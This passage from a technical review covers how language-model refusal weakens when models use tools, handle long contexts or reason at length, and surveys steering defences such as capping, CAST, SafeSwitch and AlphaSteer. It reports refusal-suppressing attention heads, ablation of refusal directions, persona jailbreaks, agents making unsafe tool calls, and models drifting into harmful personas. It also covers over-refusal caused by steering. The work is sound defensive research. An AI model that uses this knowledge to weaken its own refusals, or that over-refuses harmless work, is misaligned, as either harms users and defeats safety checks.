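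An extra safety check might help regardless of format, so Pan and colleagues also tried one that kept the schema. It refused only 45 percent of harmful requests on average. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing 66.4 percent with the schema check and 57.4 percent with SafeKeep. But the published accuracy scores, which cover equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, imply that GPT-5.4 mini handled only about 57 percent of harmless requests correctly with the schema check, against 87 percent with SafeKeep. By the same calculation, SafeKeep lowered the share of harmless requests handled correctly from about 98 to 89 percent on average. That drop matters for an agent in daily use, although the increase in refusals of harmful requests is much larger.

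### Tools and the threshold for refusal

The study of tool use that Rodríguez and colleagues published in September 2026 stresses how much of the signal survives, but they measured nearly the same thing as Pan and colleagues. Both teams applied difference-in-means to harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the answer, though Pan and colleagues called the result a refusal direction and Rodríguez and colleagues called it a harm direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction Rodríguez and colleagues fitted on chat prompts had an AUROC of 0.947 on chat prompts and 0.809 on prompts with tools, a drop not much smaller than the one Pan and colleagues found. A direction fitted on the tool prompts reached 0.892 on those prompts, and its cosine similarity to the chat direction was only 0.22, so most of the information had survived but along a different direction. In Qwen3-32B, the chat direction's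 AUROC fell only from 0.944 to 0.913.

In the same study, showing the model the tools but asking it for prose produced between 35 and 88 percent of the total fall in refusals, depending on the model. The system prompt in that test also told the model to call tools, which contradicted the instruction to write prose. Without that contradiction, showing the tools still accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the fall.

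Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusals at equal harm readings by finding each model's threshold, the reading at which it refused half of the requests, in chat and with tools. Suppose that readings run from 0 to 10 and that a model's threshold is 1 in chat but 6 with tools. It would usually refuse a request with a reading of 4 in chat but carry out a request with the same reading when it has tools. The measurements followed this pattern. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold was below the readings of all the harmful requests, so refusal in chat hardly depended on the reading. With tools, the threshold fell in the middle of the harmful requests in all eight. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in chat and with tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

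Tools also shifted the activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions, which suggests that the shift has little to do with harm. A comparison of neurons suggests that the models compute harm differently in chat and with tools. In most models, the contributions of individual neurons to the harm reading were almost identical between two halves of the data from the same setting (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45 between chat and tools. The harm reading in each setting fell more when the researchers disabled the neurons that mattered most in that setting than when they disabled those that mattered most in the other setting. The finding held in the seven models that use all their weights for every token, but not clearly in gpt-oss-20b, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

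Refusals were also easier to break when models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues gradually weakened the refusal direction, using only prompts that a model refused both with and without tools, and the refusals with tools failed first. They treat this result as suggestive, since a direction may fit one setting better than the other. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the amount of weakening needed to break a refusal may differ in an agent that reasons before it acts.

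If tools weaken refusal by lowering the refusal score, restoring the score should restore safe behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average score on harmful requests was significantly lower with tools in every model except Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, a low score predicted an unsafe tool call, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. The researchers then overwrote the projection in each tool run with its value from the matching chat prompt. This made 13 percent of the unsafe calls safe in Llama, 20 percent in Mistral, 24 percent in Qwen, 34 percent in Command R and 90 percent in Gemma.

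Most of these reversals happened because the model made no tool call, and 80 to 96 percent of the remaining calls were still unsafe. Gemma's high figure is based on few cases, since only 13 percent of its runs were unsafe to begin with. The refusal score is therefore useful as a warning sign, but restoring it at one layer does not make the agent safe.

However, removing the direction in plain chat raised refusals in Qwen and Gemma instead of lowering them, so the test probably did not use a clean refusal direction in those two models. A better direction, or an intervention at several layers, might recover more.

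### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a refusal signal has to last until the reasoning ends. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) measured this signal at each token with a refusal score, which is a linear probe's estimate of the probability of refusal. They trained the probe on 256 last-layer activations, taken at the final token of refusals to harmful requests and of ordinary answers to everyday ones. It classified over 95 percent of new examples correctly. But the refusals all followed harmful requests and came from a different dataset than the ordinary answers, so the probe may partly track harmfulness or wording.

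In models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. The collapse occurs at the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. It was steeper in deeper layers of the two models they studied most closely, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters and learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose towards the end. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop was smaller and refusals were more common.

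Because the closing tokens are nearly the same in every output, Yin and colleagues looked for the cause in what attention heads copy into them from earlier text. They took the output of one head at the cliff, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and fed the result to the probe:

contribution of a head = *w* · Δ*h* + *b*

Here *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, and Δ*h* is what that head alone adds to the residual stream. Most heads contributed little, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers named these refusal suppression heads. They have the opposite effect to the safety heads described earlier, whose removal makes a model less safe.

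A sum of contributions doesn't prove that a head matters, so Yin and colleagues also scaled down the outputs of the heads that appeared to weaken refusal most. The two small models had originally given harmful answers to about 32 percent of the requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and to 19 and 38 percent in WildJailbreak, a harder one. Reducing the outputs of the top 3 percent of heads to zero brought the harmful-response rate below 10 percent. Removing 10 percent of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers with that many removed, because losing so many heads can make a model's text incoherent. They do not recommend the procedure for practical use because a head may serve several purposes, other parts of the network can compensate for its loss, and standard software for running models does not support changing individual heads.

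They used the cliff to choose training data instead. For each example in the WildJailbreak training set, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning. They then trained on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. That is about 1.7 percent of the data, which matches their abstract but not the 1.3 percent in their introduction. On JailbreakBench, the harmful-response rate fell from 32.0 to 5.0 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2 to 3.0 percent in the smaller one. Training on the full set reduced the rates slightly further, to 2.5 and 1.0 percent. But it lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by about 2 points, while training on the 700 examples lowered them by 1 point or less.

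Safety training may need only a small number of examples, regardless of which ones are chosen. The other selection methods in the main comparison used at least 5,600 examples, so the comparison does not show how well 700 random ones would have done. Still, choosing examples by the size of the drop takes little compute, because it needs only a small probe rather than a second language model as a judge.

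### Length by itself

Agents that work for hours build up very long contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested how long contexts affect refusals by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the task's topic, or descriptions of other tasks. The researchers used the easiest version of the benchmark, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would reflect the padding more than the difficulty of the tasks.

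With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved differently. GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40 percent at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and fell to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half the starting rate according to the body. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less up to 50,000 tokens, then more as it approached its limit of 128,000. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.

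These changes are hard to interpret because the models were also getting worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's score on those tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, although Grok accepts up to 2 million tokens. A model that can no longer follow the task may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, and nonsense output does not count as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that the extra refusals came from safety training. They used the models through outside providers, whose filters may have caused some of the refusals, and without access to activations they could not distinguish a general loss of ability from weakened refusal.

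It is useful to distinguish immediate refusals, which come straight after the task description, from delayed refusals, which come after at least one tool call. Delayed refusals made up a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that looks up a victim's address and then declines to write the threatening letter has already done part of the harm, but it would count as safe in a simple refusal rate.

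Context length often makes little difference when a harmful request is stated explicitly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed such requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models handled all of the requests safely without added context and an average of 95 percent at 64,000 tokens. Most of the decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55 percent; the other 14 averaged 97 percent. Together with the filler control in the tool study, this is fairly strong evidence that more text does not by itself stop models from refusing.

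The signal can also weaken when the context is shortened. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examined a technique that converts a prompt into a compact internal form before the model answers. The researchers fitted probes for refusal on uncompressed prompts in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, then projected activations onto the probes' directions. Compression lowered the scores of harmful requests to about the level of requests that the models answer.

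By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal scores fall as a model's reasoning grows longer. The findings are compatible if the kind of text matters. Reasoning is the model's own unfinished work, comes between the request and the answer, and is the text the model is about to continue, whereas inert text gives the model nothing to act on. But the studies also used different models and text lengths, and none of them compares reasoning with inert text of the same length. Until one does, a length control for a reasoning model should put the filler where the reasoning would go.

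### Three faults

A harmful answer under load can come from three different faults, and the readings described above help to tell them apart:

| Fault | Harm reading at the request | Refusal score before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise the harm | low | low |
| Recognition does not reach the point of decision | high | low |
| The refusal signal arrives but something overrides it | high | high, then a sudden drop or no effect |

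Small models, at least, sometimes fail to recognize harmful content. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed toxic, offensive and hateful sentences with ordinary ones and asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B identified 89 to 98 percent of them when shown one sentence at a time. The models found a smaller share in longer prompts, and that share kept falling as the input grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. They missed fewer harmful sentences at the beginning of the text than elsewhere, and fewer explicit insults than veiled ones. Finding harmful sentences among mixed social media posts is harder than noticing that the user's own request is harmful, so this failure is probably less common in chat than these results might suggest. It should matter more for an agent that reads long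 documents. A low reading along a fixed direction could mean that the model failed to recognize the harm, or that the information now lies along a different direction, which refitting may reveal.

The second fault occurs when the harm reading is strong at the request but the refusal signal is weak where the answer begins. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports this pattern in three model families. Possible causes include falling attention to the request and persona drift, a gradual departure from the model's usual assistant character. Repeating the request can help identify this fault. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* reports that repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusals, which suggests that the models could still detect the harm when the request and image were close to the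 answer.

Information can also reach the right token in a form that later layers do not use. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times and can stop early to save computation. After a single pass, a probe fitted at that depth separated harmful from harmless requests with AUROCs of 0.960 to 0.982 in three models. The full-depth model's refusal direction separated them less well, with AUROCs of 0.880 to 0.966 on the same activations. The model whose refusal direction changed least between the first and last passes also lost the least refusal behaviour. The same mismatch may explain part of the fall in refusals with tools, because the chat and tool directions in Llama 3.1 8B are far apart.

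The refusal cliff is the clearest example of an override, because the score stays high through the reasoning and then particular heads push it down. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes a milder case, in which models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge when told to reply with a single letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal direction is clearest at layer 11, while the heads that select the letter are in layers 24 to 31. Disabling ten of these heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised a measure of the probability of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The effect of disabling the letter heads was small, and smaller still in Qwen3 8B, so they are at most part of the cause.

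Evidence on tool use points to more than one row of the table. Rodríguez and colleagues measured harm recognition at the last token before the answer, so the signal had reached the position that determines the response, which points to an override. Yet the harm lay along a different direction from the one used in chat, which points to a failure of transmission. Restoring the refusal score to its chat level can test between the two. If unsafe calls then stop, the signal had not arrived in usable form. If they continue, something downstream is overriding it, or the direction captures only part of what the model uses to refuse. By this test, Gemma's unsafe calls come mostly from a weak signal, while most of those in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Command R need another explanation.

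## Adding to, capping and gating activations

When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal score in agent runs, they took the correct value from a chat prompt containing the same request. A deployed model has no such prompt to copy from, so the engineer must decide in advance how far to push the activations, and on which requests, without knowing which will be harmful.

### Three operations and one example

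Let *r* be a refusal direction of length one, so that the projection *h* · *r* is an activation's refusal score. The simplest operation adds a fixed vector, which raises every score by the same amount *c*:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* *r*

Capping keeps the score from falling below a floor *f*. It adds whatever is missing and leaves the activation alone if the score is already high enough:

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *f* − *h* · *r*) *r*

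Gating adds the vector only when a test on the input or the activations calls for it:

*h*′ = *h* + *g* *c* *r*, where *g* is 1 if the test is positive and 0 if it is not

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 4. A harmful request scores 6 alone and 3 under load, and a harmless request scores 1.

| Operation | Harmful, alone | Harmful, under load | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, refuses | 3, answers | 1, answers |
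| Add 2 | 8, refuses | 5, refuses | 3, answers |
| Add 4 | 10, refuses | 7, refuses | 5, refuses |
| Floor of 5 | 6, refuses | 5, refuses | 5, refuses |
| Add 4 if the score is above 2 | 10, refuses | 7, refuses | 1, answers |

Adding 2 makes the model refuse the harmful request again and still answer the harmless one, while adding 4 makes it refuse both. The floor of 5 also makes it refuse both. No other floor would do better, because a floor raises every score below it to the same value and so erases the difference between two requests that both start out too low for a refusal. The gate works because its threshold of 2 lies between the two scores.

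Adding a constant and gating both depend on the gap between the harmful request's score of 3 and the harmless request's score of 1. To make the model refuse the first and answer the second, the constant must be more than 1 and at most 3. If a heavier load lowers the harmful score to 1.5, the constant must be more than 2.5 and at most 3, which leaves little margin. Real requests vary, and with any constant in that range the model would refuse a harmless request that scored 2. A gate on the same score has the same problem, because its threshold would have to fall between 1 and 1.5.

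Adding a constant vector shifts the activations for both requests equally, so it cannot widen the gap between them. The lost information has to come from an earlier point in the model. If the model represents the harm but that information does not reach the point of decision, a gate can read the harmfulness direction at the request itself, where the two requests may still be far apart. The alternative is to make the attention heads carry more information forward from the request.

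### What a constant push costs

Published results for fixed vectors often look like the "add 4" row. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added a refusal vector to every prompt as a baseline for its own method. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak. With the vector, the models withstood 99 to 100 percent of the attempts. But Llama answered only 4 percent of the safe questions in XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, down from 92 percent without the vector. Qwen still answered 72 percent of them, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96 to 1 percent. A weaker vector would presumably have lowered these scores less and stopped fewer attacks.

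Sparse autoencoders might allow more precise steering. They rewrite each activation as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. It had 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time. To find features involved in refusal, the researchers recorded the model refusing to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. They amplified these features on 250 other questions and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals most consistently.

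They then clamped the feature, meaning that they fixed it at a constant value whatever the input. If the feature's natural value is *a*, its direction is *d* and the clamp is *k*, the operation amounts to

*h*′ = *h* + (*k* − *a*) *d*

The push is largest where the feature was least active, which for a refusal feature should usually mean harmless requests. Clamping therefore has the same weakness as the floor of 5, and the results show it:

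| Phi-3 Mini, percent | Unchanged | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Success of attacks spread over several turns | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's answers, so the drop didn't come from refusing the test questions. The model got more of them wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. As a control, they clamped a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy. This hurt the scores as much or more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems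 to come from clamping a feature this hard, and not from refusal in particular. The evidence is limited to one other feature in one fairly small autoencoder, though clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its MMLU score, from 68 to 59 percent.

A plain safety prompt was a strong competitor. It reduced the success rate of the multi-turn attacks to 29 percent and left the MMLU score at 68 percent. However, it also raised the share of safe XSTest questions that the model refused from 22 to 55 percent.

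### The Assistant Axis

Capping requires a direction on which ordinary behaviour already scores high. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) describes one that tracks how far a model is behaving as the assistant its developers trained it to be, rather than as some other character.

The researchers worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model helped them write a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. It also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each of a role's prompts gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model identified the answers that expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers to get a vector for the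 role. They also collected answers from each model behaving normally.

The role vectors varied mainly along one direction, which was much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the first end. Lu and colleagues defined the axis by difference-in-means:

*v* = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles)

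This vector closely resembled the main direction of variation, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. They recommend the subtraction for other models because the main direction can represent something else, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B.

Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a persona. They seldom refused outright, and more often redirected the question to something harmless. For example, when Llama was playing an "eco-extremist" and the user asked how to disrupt a business, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators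 instead of the vandalism it had suggested without steering.

To measure persona drift along this axis, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one philosophical conversation, the user said relatives were worried about them, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

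Conversation length does not seem to be the main cause of drift. The text of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Practical questions could also bring a model back. Qwen began one conversation as a broker of insider-trading tips and returned to its usual range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the trials, though it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

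Drift matters for safety because models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended on the character the model played. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The correlation between a model's position after one turn and its rate of harmful answers in the next was moderate, with an absolute value of 0.39 to 0.52.

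The formula for capping in the study is a rearrangement of the one given earlier, with *v* for the axis and *τ* for the floor:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −3, so the operation adds 3*v*. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. The researchers applied this at every token and found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

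To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues examined the projections of 912,000 answers, given both in roles and as the default assistant, and compared four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and it is also about the average for the default assistant's replies. They seem to count percentiles down from the assistant end of the axis, since they call a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th. This would explain why the assistant's average is near the 25th percentile even though the assistant sits at the high end. A floor at that average will also move some ordinary replies, but usually not far.

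Capping cut harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50 percent. Without capping, 65 to 89 percent of these jailbreaks succeeded across the three models, so a 60 percent cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. The researchers picked the best settings using these same tests, which probably inflates the results slightly.

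They also replayed several conversations with capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged a user's belief that the model was waking up. In another conversation, the user had grown attached to Llama and talked about leaving the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped one recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The users were simulated, and the models did not use a reasoning mode.

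A floor suits this axis because ordinary replies already score near or above the floor. If ordinary replies score 7 to 9 and drifted replies score 2 to 5, a floor of 7 changes only the drifted ones. Ordinary harmless requests, by contrast, score lowest on the refusal direction, so any floor high enough to cause refusals would move them furthest, as in the worked example.

Capping the Assistant Axis may do little to stop an agent from arranging a drug hand-off. Bounded, practical tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, and arranging a hand-off by booking a hotel and sending three emails is that kind of task. Lu and colleagues did not test models with tools, but an agent could plausibly do all of this while staying entirely in character as a helpful assistant.

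### Steering only when a test calls for it

A gate allows a strong push on harmful requests because harmless ones receive none. The difficulty then moves to the test, which has to recognise harm in whatever the model is reading. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the best-known version, CAST, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It uses one vector to detect a kind of request and another to change the behaviour:

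*h*′ = *h* + *g* *α* *v*, where *g* = 1 if sim(*h*, proj*ₐ* *h*) > *θ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *v* is a refusal vector, *α* is its strength, *a* is the condition vector, and proj*ₐ* *h* is the part of the activation that lies along *a*. The function sim is cosine similarity, so the test measures how much of the activation points along the condition vector in either direction. A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the threshold *θ*, and whether the gate opens above or below *θ*. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate read layer 7 and opened when the similarity was below 0.048, so harmful prompts were less aligned with the condition vector than other prompts.

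Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. They tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19 to 83 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. In OLMo SFT, with 7 billion parameters, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 53 to 86 percent and refusals of harmless prompts from 5.2 to 6.0 percent. An engineer can also combine conditions, so that a model refuses prompts that contain hate speech or ask for legal opinions. Reversing a condition can make a health assistant refuse everything except health questions.

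CAST did much worse when Sheng and colleagues tested it. With CAST switched on, all three of their models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified the problems as harmful. The zeros could also mean that the gate was poorly configured for these models, but misclassification is plausible if the harmless examples used to set a gate contain little mathematics. The harmless examples used to set an agent's gate should therefore include tool calls and long documents. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of side effects, allows a cleaner test of a gate because it gives plain steering and CAST the same refusal vector at the same strength, so only the gate differs.

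According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes a rival method, the CAST software checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt. Such a gate can respond to a refusal cliff only if the prompt has already opened the gate.

SafeSwitch waits until the model has begun to answer. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, trained two small neural networks as probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. The gate multiplies them:

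*p*(unsafe answer) = *p*(harmful request) × *p*(compliance)

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply. If the product is above 0.5, it adds a trained set of weights, the refusal head, to the output layer, which turns the last activation into word probabilities. If a request is 90 percent likely to be harmful but the model is only 20 percent likely to comply, the product is 0.18, and SafeSwitch does not add the refusal head because the model will probably refuse without it. If the model is 80 percent likely to comply with the same request, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch adds the head. SafeSwitch uses activations to decide when to act, but it changes the output layer rather than the activations.

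The first probe loses accuracy once the model starts writing, since the answer is not part of the request, while the second improves. Han and colleagues let the model write three tokens before SafeSwitch decides whether to turn on the refusal head. The table compares SafeSwitch with the unchanged models and with a refusal head that is always on. The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, and the harmless ones are worded so that a model might mistake them for harmful.

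| Percent answered | Harmful: unchanged | Harmful: SafeSwitch | Harmless: unchanged | Harmless: head always on | Harmless: SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 | 11.1 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

The gate avoids much of the over-refusal that the refusal head causes alone, but compliance with harmless requests still falls by 9 to 24 points. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, barely changed in any model. The refusals also became more useful, with the share that explained the reason or offered an alternative rising from 33 to 70 percent in Llama and from 33 to 80 percent in Yi.

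Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on SORRY-Bench instructions, so the results in the harmful column are better than they would be on unfamiliar requests. When they trained Llama's refusal head only on another benchmark, TrustLLM, the model answered 30 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 7 percent. The probes also tended to miss a harmful query hidden among safe ones. This is similar to what happens under load, so SafeSwitch may be weakest when a long context surrounds the request.

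SCANS uses a gate for the opposite problem, over-refusal. Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, let the gate choose the sign of the push:

*h*′ = *h* + *σ* *α* *v*, where *σ* = 1 if the request seems harmful and −1 if it seems harmless

SCANS uses a rule similar to the one Zou and colleagues used in 2023, but with a more elaborate test. It appends a word of agreement such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of that word. It compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests. If the similarity falls below a threshold, SCANS treats the request as harmless and subtracts the refusal vector in the middle layers.

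In Llama 2 7B, refusals fell from 58 to 9 percent on the safe questions in XSTest and from 54 to 0.3 percent on OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words. Across four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, refusals fell by an average of 25 percentage points on the safe XSTest questions and 26 on OKTest. In Llama 2 7B, refusals of the harmful questions in XSTest also fell, from 100 to 93.5 percent, and the MMLU score dropped from 47.2 to 40.5 percent. The two 13-billion-parameter models each lost less than a point on MMLU.

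SCANS's results depend heavily on the threshold, which Cao and colleagues set at 0.75 for Llama 2 7B. At 0.80 the model refused only 71 percent of the harmful questions in XSTest, and at 0.70 it refused 33 percent of the safe ones. If load shifts the similarity by a few hundredths, a threshold chosen in plain chat could fail. A mistake also does more harm with SCANS than with an ordinary gate. In the worked example, an ordinary gate that misses the harmful request leaves the request's score at 3, but SCANS with a push of 2 would lower it to 1.

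### Steering that spares harmless activations

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with one calculated from the activation itself:

*h*′ = *h* + *λ* Δ*h*

Δ is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another, and *λ* sets the strength. The researchers choose Δ so that Δ*h* is close to zero for harmless activations and close to the refusal vector *r* for harmful ones.

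For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The second is always 0 for harmless requests, as in (3, 0) and (5, 0), while a harmful request gives (4, 2). Let Δ ignore the first number and multiply *r* by half the second. The harmless activations then receive nothing, however large their first number is, and the harmful one receives *r*.

When activations have thousands of numbers, the method has two steps. The first collects many harmless activations and finds the directions in which they have almost no extent, called the null space. A projection matrix *P* keeps only the part of an activation *h* that lies in the null space, so *P**h* is close to zero for anything that resembles the harmless examples. The second step finds a matrix *M* that turns *P**h* into *r* for each harmful activation, with a penalty on large entries to avoid overfitting. The product *MP* is Δ. Real harmless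 activations extend at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the method treats the directions with the least extent as empty, and harmless activations still change very slightly.

Sheng and colleagues compared the result with plain steering and with CAST. Each cell gives the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order:

| Method | Jailbreaks withstood | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
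|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 / 21 / 25 | 92 / 97 / 82 | 81 / 96 / 79 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 / 100 / 99 | 4 / 72 / 6 | 65 / 1 / 0 |
| CAST | 81 / 67 / 73 | 90 / 94 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98 | 91 / 96 / 79 | 84 / 95 / 79 |

AlphaSteer stops nearly as many attacks as the constant push and barely worsens answers to harmless questions. Sheng and colleagues have not shown that it works as well on reasoning models. The ranking may also depend on who runs the comparison. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a single number to adjust the strength for each token. It reports a better balance than AlphaSteer on three models, and that AlphaSteer caused the largest loss of ability on Qwen2.5 7B. Sheng and colleagues found almost no loss on that model.

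Load could make AlphaSteer miss harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. In the small example, if load changes the harmful activation from (4, 2) to (4, 0.5), the push shrinks to a quarter of *r*. If the second number falls to zero, the activation looks the same as a harmless one and gets no push. When a harmless request has an unfamiliar format, tool specifications might move its activation in directions absent from harmless chat prompts, and Δ could turn that movement into a refusal. An engineer using AlphaSteer in an agent should therefore collect harmless activations from agent prompts as well as from chat.

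### Steering towards a safe answer

Refusal is not always the best response. A character in a crime game has to be able to talk about robberies, and a flat refusal would interrupt the game. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, designed SafeSteer to produce a safe answer on the same topic. It computes a separate vector for each category of harm, such as hate speech or physical harm:

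*w* (category) = (mean activation over safe texts) − (mean activation over unsafe texts in the category)

SafeSteer adds a multiple of this vector to the output of the attention heads at one layer, for every token. In one version, the researchers pair safe texts with unsafe ones and keep only the half of the pairs whose activations differ most, because they consider small differences to be mostly noise. When asked for insults for someone pale, the unsteered model supplied them, while the steered model suggested telling the person to get some sunlight or asking whether they were okay.

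The results varied widely between models. Ghosh and colleagues tested three categories of harmful questions from the CatQA dataset. In Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers started between 80 and 93 percent and fell to zero in all three categories. In Llama 2 7B, it fell from 80 percent to zero in two categories, but only from 70 to 60 percent for adult content.

These figures come from vectors whose safe texts were general instructions. When the safe texts were on the same topics as the harmful questions, steering worked less well, and unsafe answers in Llama 2 7B fell only to between 55 and 65 percent. This goes against the usual advice to match the two groups of texts closely. The difference in topic may help by moving the answer away from the harmful subject.

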